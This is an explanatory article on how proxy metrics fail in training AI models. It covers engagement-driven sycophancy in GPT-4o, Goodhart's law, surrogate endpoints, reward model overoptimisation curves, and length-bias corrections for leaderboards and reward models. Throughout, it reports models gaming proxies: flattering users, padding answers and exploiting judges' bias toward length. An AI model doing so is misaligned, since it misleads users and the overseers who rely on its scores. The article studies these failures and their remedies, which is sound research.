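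In early December, Sam Altman told OpenAI employees to put most side projects on hold and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that these signals include one-click feedback, which had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects. This kind of training was attractive because internal dashboards showed that it had raised the number of daily users, an increase that someone who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump". OpenAI had aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but missed the target, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

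Much of this comes from unnamed employees and internal memos, and a company goal is not a training reward. OpenAI could gain 5% more daily users by making answers faster or more accurate, and the memos, as reported, contain no request for a more flattering model. Still, the earlier decision on HH showed how such a goal can affect a launch when the other evidence is a tester's unease.

Adverts may add to the pressure, since more use gives a company more chances to show them. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in the week it began testing adverts, argues this in DT Next's *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made*. Hitzig expects the first adverts to follow OpenAI's rules but fears that later ones won't, just as Facebook failed to keep its early privacy promises under a business model that rewarded engagement. Hitzig relies on earlier reporting for the claim that OpenAI already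 optimises for daily users, so the article is better read as an informed prediction than as new evidence of what the company does.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

Social media companies have used engagement as a target for much longer than AI companies have, and researchers have compared the results with what users say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) makes this comparison for Twitter, whose algorithm ranked tweets by predicting actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes.

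In February 2023, a study recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The second set was the baseline, since it reflects whom people chose to follow without further ranking. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

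Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform than a chronological feed did. But across all tweets, people said they wanted the algorithm's choices only very slightly more than the baseline's (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility to people on the other political side (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17).

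Stanford University (2026) reports a similar conflict in a newer study of the same platform, now called X. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that matched those values. The researchers attribute this to people looking for content they agree with but reacting to content that offends them.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They scored each person's twenty or so tweets 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the person wanted more like them, and kept the ten with the highest scores. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so people were partly asking for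 a more comfortable feed. When the researchers broke ties between tweets with the same score by favouring the less hostile one, hostile content fell sharply without this loss of tweets from the other side, so there are options besides ranking by clicks or survey answers alone.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and twenty tweets are far fewer than a platform can choose from. The study also measured immediate reactions, whereas Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that changed people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on political polarisation.

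An assistant can serve its users' stated preferences more easily than a feed can, because users can tell it what they want in plain words. But it also writes each reply for one person, so it can flatter that person in particular, whereas a feed has to select from what other people have written.

### The case for engagement

Engagement has a serious defence, based largely on return visits. A developer can't see what most people want from a conversation, but the people themselves usually know. Someone who comes back to an assistant has chosen to spend time with it rather than use a web search, a colleague or a rival product. Return visits also reflect what happened after the conversation ended, so among metrics that are easy to collect, retention is the most likely to reflect what users think of the help in hindsight.

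Asking people directly also has problems. The few who answer may not be typical. Chai's star ratings were so uniformly high that they did little to distinguish better replies from worse ones, and Milli and colleagues found that people's stated wishes favoured their own political side. What people say can also conflict with what they do, and it can be unclear which to trust. A writer may ask for harsh criticism but keep returning to the assistant that gives encouragement. The writer may be avoiding useful advice, or may need the encouragement to finish the book.

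Irvine and colleagues hold that the purpose of a social chatbot is to be engaging and entertaining. On this view, a long conversation already gives users what they came for, rather than serving as a proxy for some later result, and it would be a mistake to judge a role-playing game by task completion.

It is also unclear who should decide whether a model is good for its users. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, devoted users protested, partly because they found its successor cold (Fortune, 2026). Only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose the old model every day, but their behavior fully matched what they said they wanted. Anyone who thinks the model was bad for them therefore needs evidence about something other than their preferences, such as their health or relationships.

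The case for targeting retention is strongest where people need the product regularly, can easily leave and can tell whether it has helped. Programmers who pay for their own coding assistant and use it every day meet all three conditions fairly well. Retention is less informative when the need is rare. People might use an excellent tax return assistant only once a year, and they may stop needing one that teaches them to write spreadsheet formulas once they have learned. In both cases, a team that aimed for weekly visits would be working against its users' interests.

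The entertainment argument justifies measuring enjoyment, but message counts measure it imperfectly, even for a companion chatbot. Chai's longest conversations did not coincide with its highest retention. People can also keep chatting after they stop enjoying it, out of habit or because they find it hard to stop.

A harder problem for retention is that an assistant can harm users in ways they don't connect with it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long OpenAI and MIT study of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused these outcomes, but people who were already lonely or distressed may also have used the chatbot more.

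*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this uncertainty by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Most were not mainly looking for company, as 84.4% said productivity was their most frequent use. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Their comments suggest this happened because they asked other people for help when they had no assistant.

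The statistical evidence is moderate, and participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected how they described their feelings. Participants who gave up the assistant reported less loneliness, but they also lost a tool that most of them used for work, and some may reasonably think its help is worth being lonelier. They could make that choice deliberately only if they knew about the effect. A person who returns every morning because the assistant writes good emails has little reason to notice that they now talk to their colleagues less.

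## Why can a proxy rise while the outcome falls?

Bing's query count rose when a bug ruined its search results, even though heavy use is usually a sign of a good search engine. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once somebody uses it to control something. The popular wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits it to Strathern in 1997.

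Neither wording explains why the pattern collapses. Some causes only make the outcome improve less than the proxy suggests, while others make it fall. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Response length can fail as a proxy through any of them.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose a team generates several answers to a question and keeps the longest. An answer's length depends partly on how much useful content it has and partly on how wordy the model happened to be that time. The longest answer probably has more content than average but is also wordier, so its length overstates how much better it is than the others. Any inexact measure has this fault. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this kind of failure to picking basketball players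 by height alone.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect for a simple case. Let the proxy score be the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with an average of zero. The expected quality of an answer with score $\hat x$ is then

$$E[X \mid \hat x] = \hat x \, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

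If quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better in quality. But expected quality still rises with the score, however high the score goes, so this kind of noise makes the gain in quality smaller than the gain in score but cannot make the outcome fall.

That reassurance disappears if the proxy is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is useless but gets an enormous score because it triggers a fault in the scoring model. A system that picks the best of 10 answers will choose such an answer about 1% of the time, and one that picks the best of 1,000 will do so about 63% of the time, so searching harder makes the result worse. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that optimising the proxy too far is either useless for the true goal or harmful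 to it, depending on how common these large errors are. They call the first case the weak form of Goodhart's law and the second the strong form.

Extremal failure happens when optimisation moves the proxy outside the range in which it worked. A support team may find that 150-word answers solve more problems than 50-word answers, because the short ones leave out steps. This doesn't show that 1,000-word answers would be better still, and the team has no data on them if the old assistant never wrote answers that long. Gao and colleagues use nearly the same example, and report seeing trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure, since a system's behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

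Causal failure happens when a team directly changes a proxy that doesn't cause the outcome. For example, some answers may be both long and good because the assistant had a lot of relevant information. Telling the assistant to write more would then add words but no information. The plainest case in Manheim and Garrabrant's paper is a teacher who raises pupils' grades by altering them, without the pupils learning any more.

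Adversarial failure requires someone whose goals differ from those of the person who set the metric. Officials in French-colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rats' tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Something similar might happen with response length if a company buys its assistant from a supplier and writes a minimum average length into the contract to ensure thoroughness. The supplier could comply by adding an irrelevant paragraph about opening hours to every answer.

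*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects to two of these categories. It argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, since ordinary noise can't explain a falling outcome. Goodhart's own wording, about pressure for the sake of control, is closest to causal failure.

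### Padding the short answers

Causal failure is easy to miss on a dashboard. Suppose a support assistant handles 100 cases. Its 50 long answers resolve 80% of their cases, and its 50 short answers resolve 60%. The team notices the difference and tells the new version to write more. The new version pads 40 of the short answers with needless text that hides the useful step, so those answers resolve only 50% of their cases.

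| Answers | Cases resolved, old version | Cases resolved, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Long without padding | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Padded | – | 20 of 40 |
| Short | 30 of 50 | 6 of 10 |
| All | 70 of 100 | 66 of 100 |

Resolution has fallen from 70% to 66%, but the dashboard still shows long answers doing better than short ones. The new version's 90 long answers, including the padded ones, resolve 60 cases, or 66.7%, while its short answers resolve 60%. The correlation between being long and resolving the case has shrunk from 0.22 to 0.04 but is still positive.

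The team mistakenly treated a difference between existing answers as a forecast of what padding would do. Padding would have led to 78 resolved cases only if it had made the short answers as good as the long ones, but the old long answers did well because of their content, and padding copied only their length. To see the harm, the team has to compare the two versions, which an A/B test does. By the sample-size formula given earlier, with the usual two-sided threshold of $z = 1.96$, the test needs about 2,100 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of four points.

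Medical statisticians call a proxy for a patient's outcome a surrogate endpoint. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) gave the name "surrogate paradox" to cases where a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, people often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who do are more likely to die of heart problems. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these extra beats. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) recounts that they were approved on this kind of evidence, before any trial had shown that they saved lives.

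The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested this. It recruited patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The investigators assigned patients to groups only after confirming that a drug suppressed their extra beats, so the surrogate responded to treatment in everyone who took part.

Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early. They could not explain how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

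Chance is not a plausible explanation for a difference this large. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, puts the overall risk of death at 2.5 times that of placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). According to the review, doctors later applied the result too widely, to patients with heart conditions that the trial had not studied. So the trial is strong evidence that suppressing extra beats was a bad guide to survival for these drugs in these patients, but it doesn't show that every treatment that improves a surrogate is suspect.

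### Prentice's criterion

In the same year that the trial's first results appeared, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict rule for when a measure deserves the name "surrogate". Once the surrogate is known, the true outcome must no longer depend on which treatment the patient received. For a yes-or-no outcome $T$, a surrogate $S$ and a treatment $Z$, this means

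$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome, so that $P(T \mid S)$ differs from $P(T)$. Prentice wrote the rule for death rates over time, but the idea is the same in that any effect the treatment has on the outcome must act through the surrogate.

Response length fails this test in the padding example. Short answers resolve 60% of cases in both versions, as the rule requires, but long answers resolve 80% in the old version and 66.7% in the new one. The chance that a long answer resolves a case therefore depends on which version produced it.

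A surrogate that fails can pass if it records more detail. Prentice discusses cancer recurrence as a surrogate for death and suggests that, if treatments lead to different kinds of recurrence, recording the kind might solve the problem. Similarly, if the team in the padding example sorts answers into short, padded and detailed, the resolution rates are 60%, 50% and 80% for both versions. The new version does worse only because it writes more padded answers, which the improved proxy would count.

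Prentice also stresses that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when doctors compare two drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is probably a poor one for drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, a team can't validate length once and rely on it for every later change. Length might be a reasonable way to compare two assistants that differ in how many steps of a procedure they include, but it would be useless if they differ because one was told to be wordy.

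A proxy that passes Prentice's test can still mislead. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the test doesn't establish that changing the surrogate changes the outcome, because something else may influence both. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from VanderWeele for judging the risk of the paradox, and all three apply to an assistant that has started to write longer answers.

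A change might improve the surrogate but harm the outcome by another route. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives the example of a drug that improves the surrogate but carries a risk of lethal toxicity. Similarly, an assistant told to be thorough may include more steps but stop asking what the user meant. VanderWeele also asks whether something else might explain the link between surrogate and outcome. Users who describe their problem in detail may get longer answers and also be easier to help. Finally, the change may affect the surrogate in some people, while the surrogate affects the outcome in others. If longer answers help beginners but the new version mostly lengthens its answers to experts, average length could rise while few users would benefit.

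### How far can training push a score?

The padding example involved a single change, but training makes many small ones, each chosen because it raises the score, so a proxy that starts out useful can become harmful as training continues. Overoptimisation means continuing to optimise the proxy past the point where the true objective starts to fall. Finding that point requires measuring the true objective repeatedly during training, which is expensive when the measurement depends on human judgement.

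Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, avoided the expense by using a model in place of people. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and treated its scores as the true scores. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. These smaller models served as proxies. The researchers could then optimise an assistant against a proxy and check the assistant's true score at any point.

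They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the system keeps whichever of $n$ answers the proxy scores highest, as Chai's app did with four. To express how far either method had moved from the original assistant, they used the square root of the KL divergence introduced earlier, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. The true score followed a different curve for each method:

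$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant $a$ sets how quickly the true score rises at the start, and $b$ sets how strongly it bends downwards. Both depend on the proxy and on the method. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence follows from $n$ alone:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The table shows the best-of-$n$ curve with the illustrative values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$.

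| Distance $d$ | Answers to choose from, $n$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

The true score peaks at $d = 2$, when the system picks the best of about 147 answers. Choosing from 22,000 answers takes 150 times as much work and gives a worse result, and at $d = 4$ the system's choice is no better than a single answer taken at random. The proxy score rises throughout, so somebody who watches only the proxy would think the system was steadily improving.

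With the same constants, the reinforcement learning curve peaks much later, at $d = e^3$, or about 20, and returns to zero at about 55. But reinforcement learning also covers distance far faster, because each training step starts where the last one ended, while best-of-$n$ sampling stays close to the original model, so the later peak doesn't make reinforcement learning safer. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. When they plotted the true score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

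Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tried 60,000. The true score curved downwards less with bigger reward models. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of any size did little better than chance. A larger assistant gained less from optimisation against the reward model because it started from a higher score, and its true score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one's.

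In these experiments, the standard KL penalty worked like stopping the training early. It did not raise the true score that the assistant reached at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their set-up.

They link the two constants to the mechanisms described above. Ordinary noise in the proxy makes the true score rise more slowly than the proxy score, and $a$ reflects this effect. They attribute the downward bend, $b$, mainly to extremal failure, as the assistant's answers become less like those the reward model learned from. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so nothing in the curves represents adversarial failure. They expected that the curves might break down for more capable models.

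The biggest limitation is the "gold" model. Comparing against it measures how far one reward model departs from another, and both came from the same family, so they may share mistakes. The comparison can't show how far people's judgements depart from what people want. Wen and colleagues found that second gap when programmers approved more of a model's programs after it was trained, although no more of them worked. With real users both gaps are present, so the true peak may come earlier than such curves suggest.

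### What later work confirmed and limited

The rise and fall also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested direct preference optimisation and similar methods, using GPT-4's comparisons of answers as a stand-in for the ground truth. The win rate rose with distance from the starting model and then fell. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted this curve well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, the same shape as their best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about as well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact equation. The study also found that smaller models, and models allowed less distance, relied more on simple features such as length.

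*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) adds theoretical support by describing a proof that best-of-$n$ sampling overoptimises when $n$ is large and the reward model's error stays fixed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) goes further, claiming that Gao and colleagues' curves prove Goodhart's law. That claim is too strong for a result about simulated preferences, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang's work implies that the law takes different forms depending on the proxy's errors.

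Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of $K$, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The comparisons cover at most $2M$ different answers and contain no information about the rest, so the most anyone could do with them is pick the best of those $2M$. If quality is normally distributed, the best of many draws improves very slowly, in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. The limit from $K$ is the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues saw at small distances.

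The useful distance $K$ therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A developer with ten times as many comparisons can justify increasing $K$ by about 2.3, but going further risks overoptimisation. By the formula, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about a quarter.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true reward. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise, and about 95% to 96% when a third of the labels were flipped at random. A plain logarithm did nearly as well, and for the smallest proxy the two formulas were statistically indistinguishable,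 so the data strongly support slow growth but only weakly support the square root. The study also kept the synthetic set-up, and it selected among existing answers instead of training an assistant.

### What the objective leaves out

A proxy can measure something with perfect accuracy and still do harm, because it leaves out something else that people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this with a mathematical model. A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another falls. The person gives a machine an objective that includes fewer than $L$ of the attributes.

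Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents people's limited attention. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The table follows the system from an invented starting point, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

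| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the objective and true utility rise together, because revenue and engagement are scarce and can be increased with little loss elsewhere. After true utility peaks, each further gain in revenue and engagement adds less utility than the resulting loss of diversity and well-being takes away. The last step is the most lopsided, with the objective rising by 0.1 and utility falling by almost 2.

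Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. First, if the machine settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. Second, under certain conditions, optimising the objective far enough pushes utility below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes.

Those conditions are demanding. The machine must push its objective to the limit. Extreme changes must be impossible or undesirable, which holds, for instance, if each attribute brings less and less benefit per unit of resources as it grows. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall very far. In the table nothing can fall below zero, so the damage stops at 14.1. The theorem also describes only the end of the process, not how soon the harm begins.

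The model partly fits an assistant's answers. The reader's attention is the limited resource, and a reward for thoroughness that ignores reading time gives the assistant no reason to stop adding text. But if readers can easily skip the padding, they lose little time, so utility can't fall far. The theorem is most worrying for omitted attributes with no such limit, like the health of a user who is losing touch with reality.

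### When is it safe to optimise a proxy?

It is nearly impossible to design a proxy that nobody can exploit, however they optimise it. Aouad and colleagues cite a result by Skalse and colleagues (2022) showing that, apart from trivial cases, such a proxy has to rank all possible behaviours in the same order as the true objective. In practice, a proxy's safety depends on how far a developer optimises it and on what happens to everything it leaves out.

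In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimising an incomplete objective is safe if the machine leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, because every gain in the objective is then a gain in utility. But designers usually can't list everything they have left out. Teams can approximate this condition for the omissions they have thought of by using guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen by more than a set margin.

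The model's other remedy is to change the objective as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. In the recommendation example, this is $1/(2s)$ for an attribute at level $s$. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to choose the first two as the objective at that moment. When all four reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and there is no longer a reason to favor revenue and engagement quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility keeps rising if people repeatedly choose the most sensitive attributes and let the machine take only a small step each time. The proof assumes that the machine wastes nothing. If it might destroy a lot of well-being for a little revenue, the only guaranteed way to avoid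 a loss is to switch it off at once.

Gao and colleagues' curves also suggest that training in short stages works better than one long run, if developers collect new preferences on the assistant's latest answers and train a new reward model between stages. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, splitting a run of length $d$ into $k$ equal stages raises the final true score by $b\,d \log k$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, one reinforcement learning run to $d = 4$ reaches a true score of 2.6, while four runs of length 1, each with a new reward model, reach 4. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their formula without testing it, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages. New data also don't help with ordinary noise or with mistakes that annotators make every time.

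A proxy is safest when it causes the outcome or measures it almost directly, and when its errors are small even for unusual answers. Unit tests that cover what a program must do come close to meeting these conditions. Response length comes close only in special cases, such as when users fail because an answer leaves out a step. A team in that position can have the assistant add the missing steps, keep answers within lengths that users have already handled, and stop lengthening them when the new version no longer resolves more cases than the old one.

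## Can a score be corrected for length?

If a score overrates long answers, developers can try to remove the effect of length from it when they compare finished models, train the reward model, or train the assistant. In each case, they hope to get a better proxy that still takes little computation.

### Win rates at equal length

AlpacaEval is an automatic test that gives a model 805 instructions and has an LLM judge compare its answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The judge liked long answers, so developers could raise a model's win rate by having it write more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimated what each model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. (GPT-4 Turbo, now long out of date, was both the judge and the baseline.)

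They fitted a regression to the judge's choices. For model $m$ and instruction $x$, the predicted chance of a win is

$$P(\text{win}) = \operatorname{logistic}\left(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + \psi_m \gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The first term, $\theta_m$, is the model's general strength against the baseline. In the second, $\Delta$ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi_m$ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so making a very long answer even longer has little further effect. The third term accounts for how easy or hard each instruction is for the baseline. To correct a win rate, Dubois and colleagues set $\Delta$ to zero, keep the other terms, and average the predictions over all the instructions.

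Suppose a model has $\theta = -0.2$ and $\phi = 0.8$, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term adds about 0.61, so the predicted win rate is 60% if we ignore the third term. Without the length term, it falls to 45%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows three models' win rates in per cent.

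| Model and score | Told to be concise | No instruction | Told to give detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, uncorrected | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, corrected | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), uncorrected | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), corrected | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1, uncorrected | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, corrected | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

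The instruction to give detail raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 14.3 points before the correction and by 1.6 points after it. Being concise still lowered its corrected score by 8.1 points, perhaps because the concise answers left out content that deserved credit. The correction worked less well for Claude 2.1, which could still gain five points by writing more.

Correcting for length moved models with short answers up the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places, while Snorkel's tuned version of Mistral, which averaged 2,616, fell eight. The models that fell the most were open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers.

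The correction also raised the ranking's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although this gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The Arena's voters tend to favour long answers too, so agreement with them can't show that a score is free of length bias. It suggests only that the judge had overrated length more than the voters did.

The regression also can't separate losses caused by short answers from losses caused by bad ones. If a developer cuts a model's weak answers down to a few characters and leaves the strong ones alone, the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would have done well at full length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the win rate was 3.7% before correction and 25.9% after. Adding a mild penalty on large values of $\phi_m$ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%. A model that often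 leaves out the last step of a procedure could benefit in the same way without anyone intending it.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a similar correction for human votes. Chatbot Arena's scores come from a Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that reward models use, so LMSYS added terms for style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \operatorname{logistic}\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right)$$

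Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths. The four style features are length in tokens and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, put on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The leaderboard then ranks models by $\beta$ alone.

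Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. Between two equally strong models, one with a length advantage of one standard deviation would therefore win about 56% of the votes. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists.

The table shows how some models' overall ranks changed, depending on what LMSYS held constant.

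| Model | Nothing | Length | Formatting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Claude 3 Opus gained much more from correcting for formatting than from correcting for length, even though length matters more on average. Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and moved from fourth to third on hard prompts, although LMSYS lists it among the models that rose substantially.

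LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. If a model works through a reasoning problem step by step, its answer may be longer and more likely to be right, and correcting for length would then remove credit the model had earned. The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* noted that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so the search leaderboard went back to showing uncorrected scores by default. Arena, as LMArena is now called, publishes both corrected and uncorrected scores for text, vision, search and documents.

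### Removing length from the reward model

Correcting a leaderboard for length doesn't make the models on it less wordy. To change how an assistant writes, developers have to change its training, and many start with the reward model.

The simplest approach is to balance the preference data. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until the preferred answer was, for example, 20 tokens longer as often as it was 20 tokens shorter. This worked well on Stack, the set of technical questions. The assistant's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and simulated annotators preferred them to answers from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the balanced reward model matched people's preferences on only 52.6% of pairs, little better than chance.

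Adding pairs caused less damage. Singhal and colleagues paired answers that people had rejected with good answers to different questions, and marked the rejected answers as better because they were relevant. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, and accuracy rose slightly. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) uses extra pairs designed to separate length from content. Some pairs have similar content at different lengths, and others have different content at similar lengths. For instance, one pair might give the same refund instructions in 60 words and in 160, while another might contain two 100-word replies, only one of which has the right instructions. Kim and colleagues report less length bias and more concise answers after training.

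Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, keep the original data and split the score instead. Their reward model puts out two numbers, one for quality ($r_Q$) and one for length ($r_L$), and learns to predict people's choices from the sum. Training also minimises

$$|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

where $L$ is the answer's length and $\rho$ is the correlation. This pushes the quality score towards no correlation with length and the length score towards a perfect one. A further term keeps the two scores from relying on the same internal features. The developer then throws the length score away and trains the assistant on the quality score alone.

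*ODIN* used about 22,000 human comparisons and a 7-billion-parameter model, and its quality score had a correlation of −0.03 with length. The score agreed with people on 69.2% of test pairs, nearly as many as an ordinary reward model (70.1%). *ODIN* then compares assistants whose answers have about the same average length, a sensible way to keep the judge's own bias out of the result. When answers averaged more than 210 tokens, GPT-4 preferred the assistants trained with ODIN. Eight students who rated answers to 60 prompts also preferred them, although their guidelines told them to value brevity.

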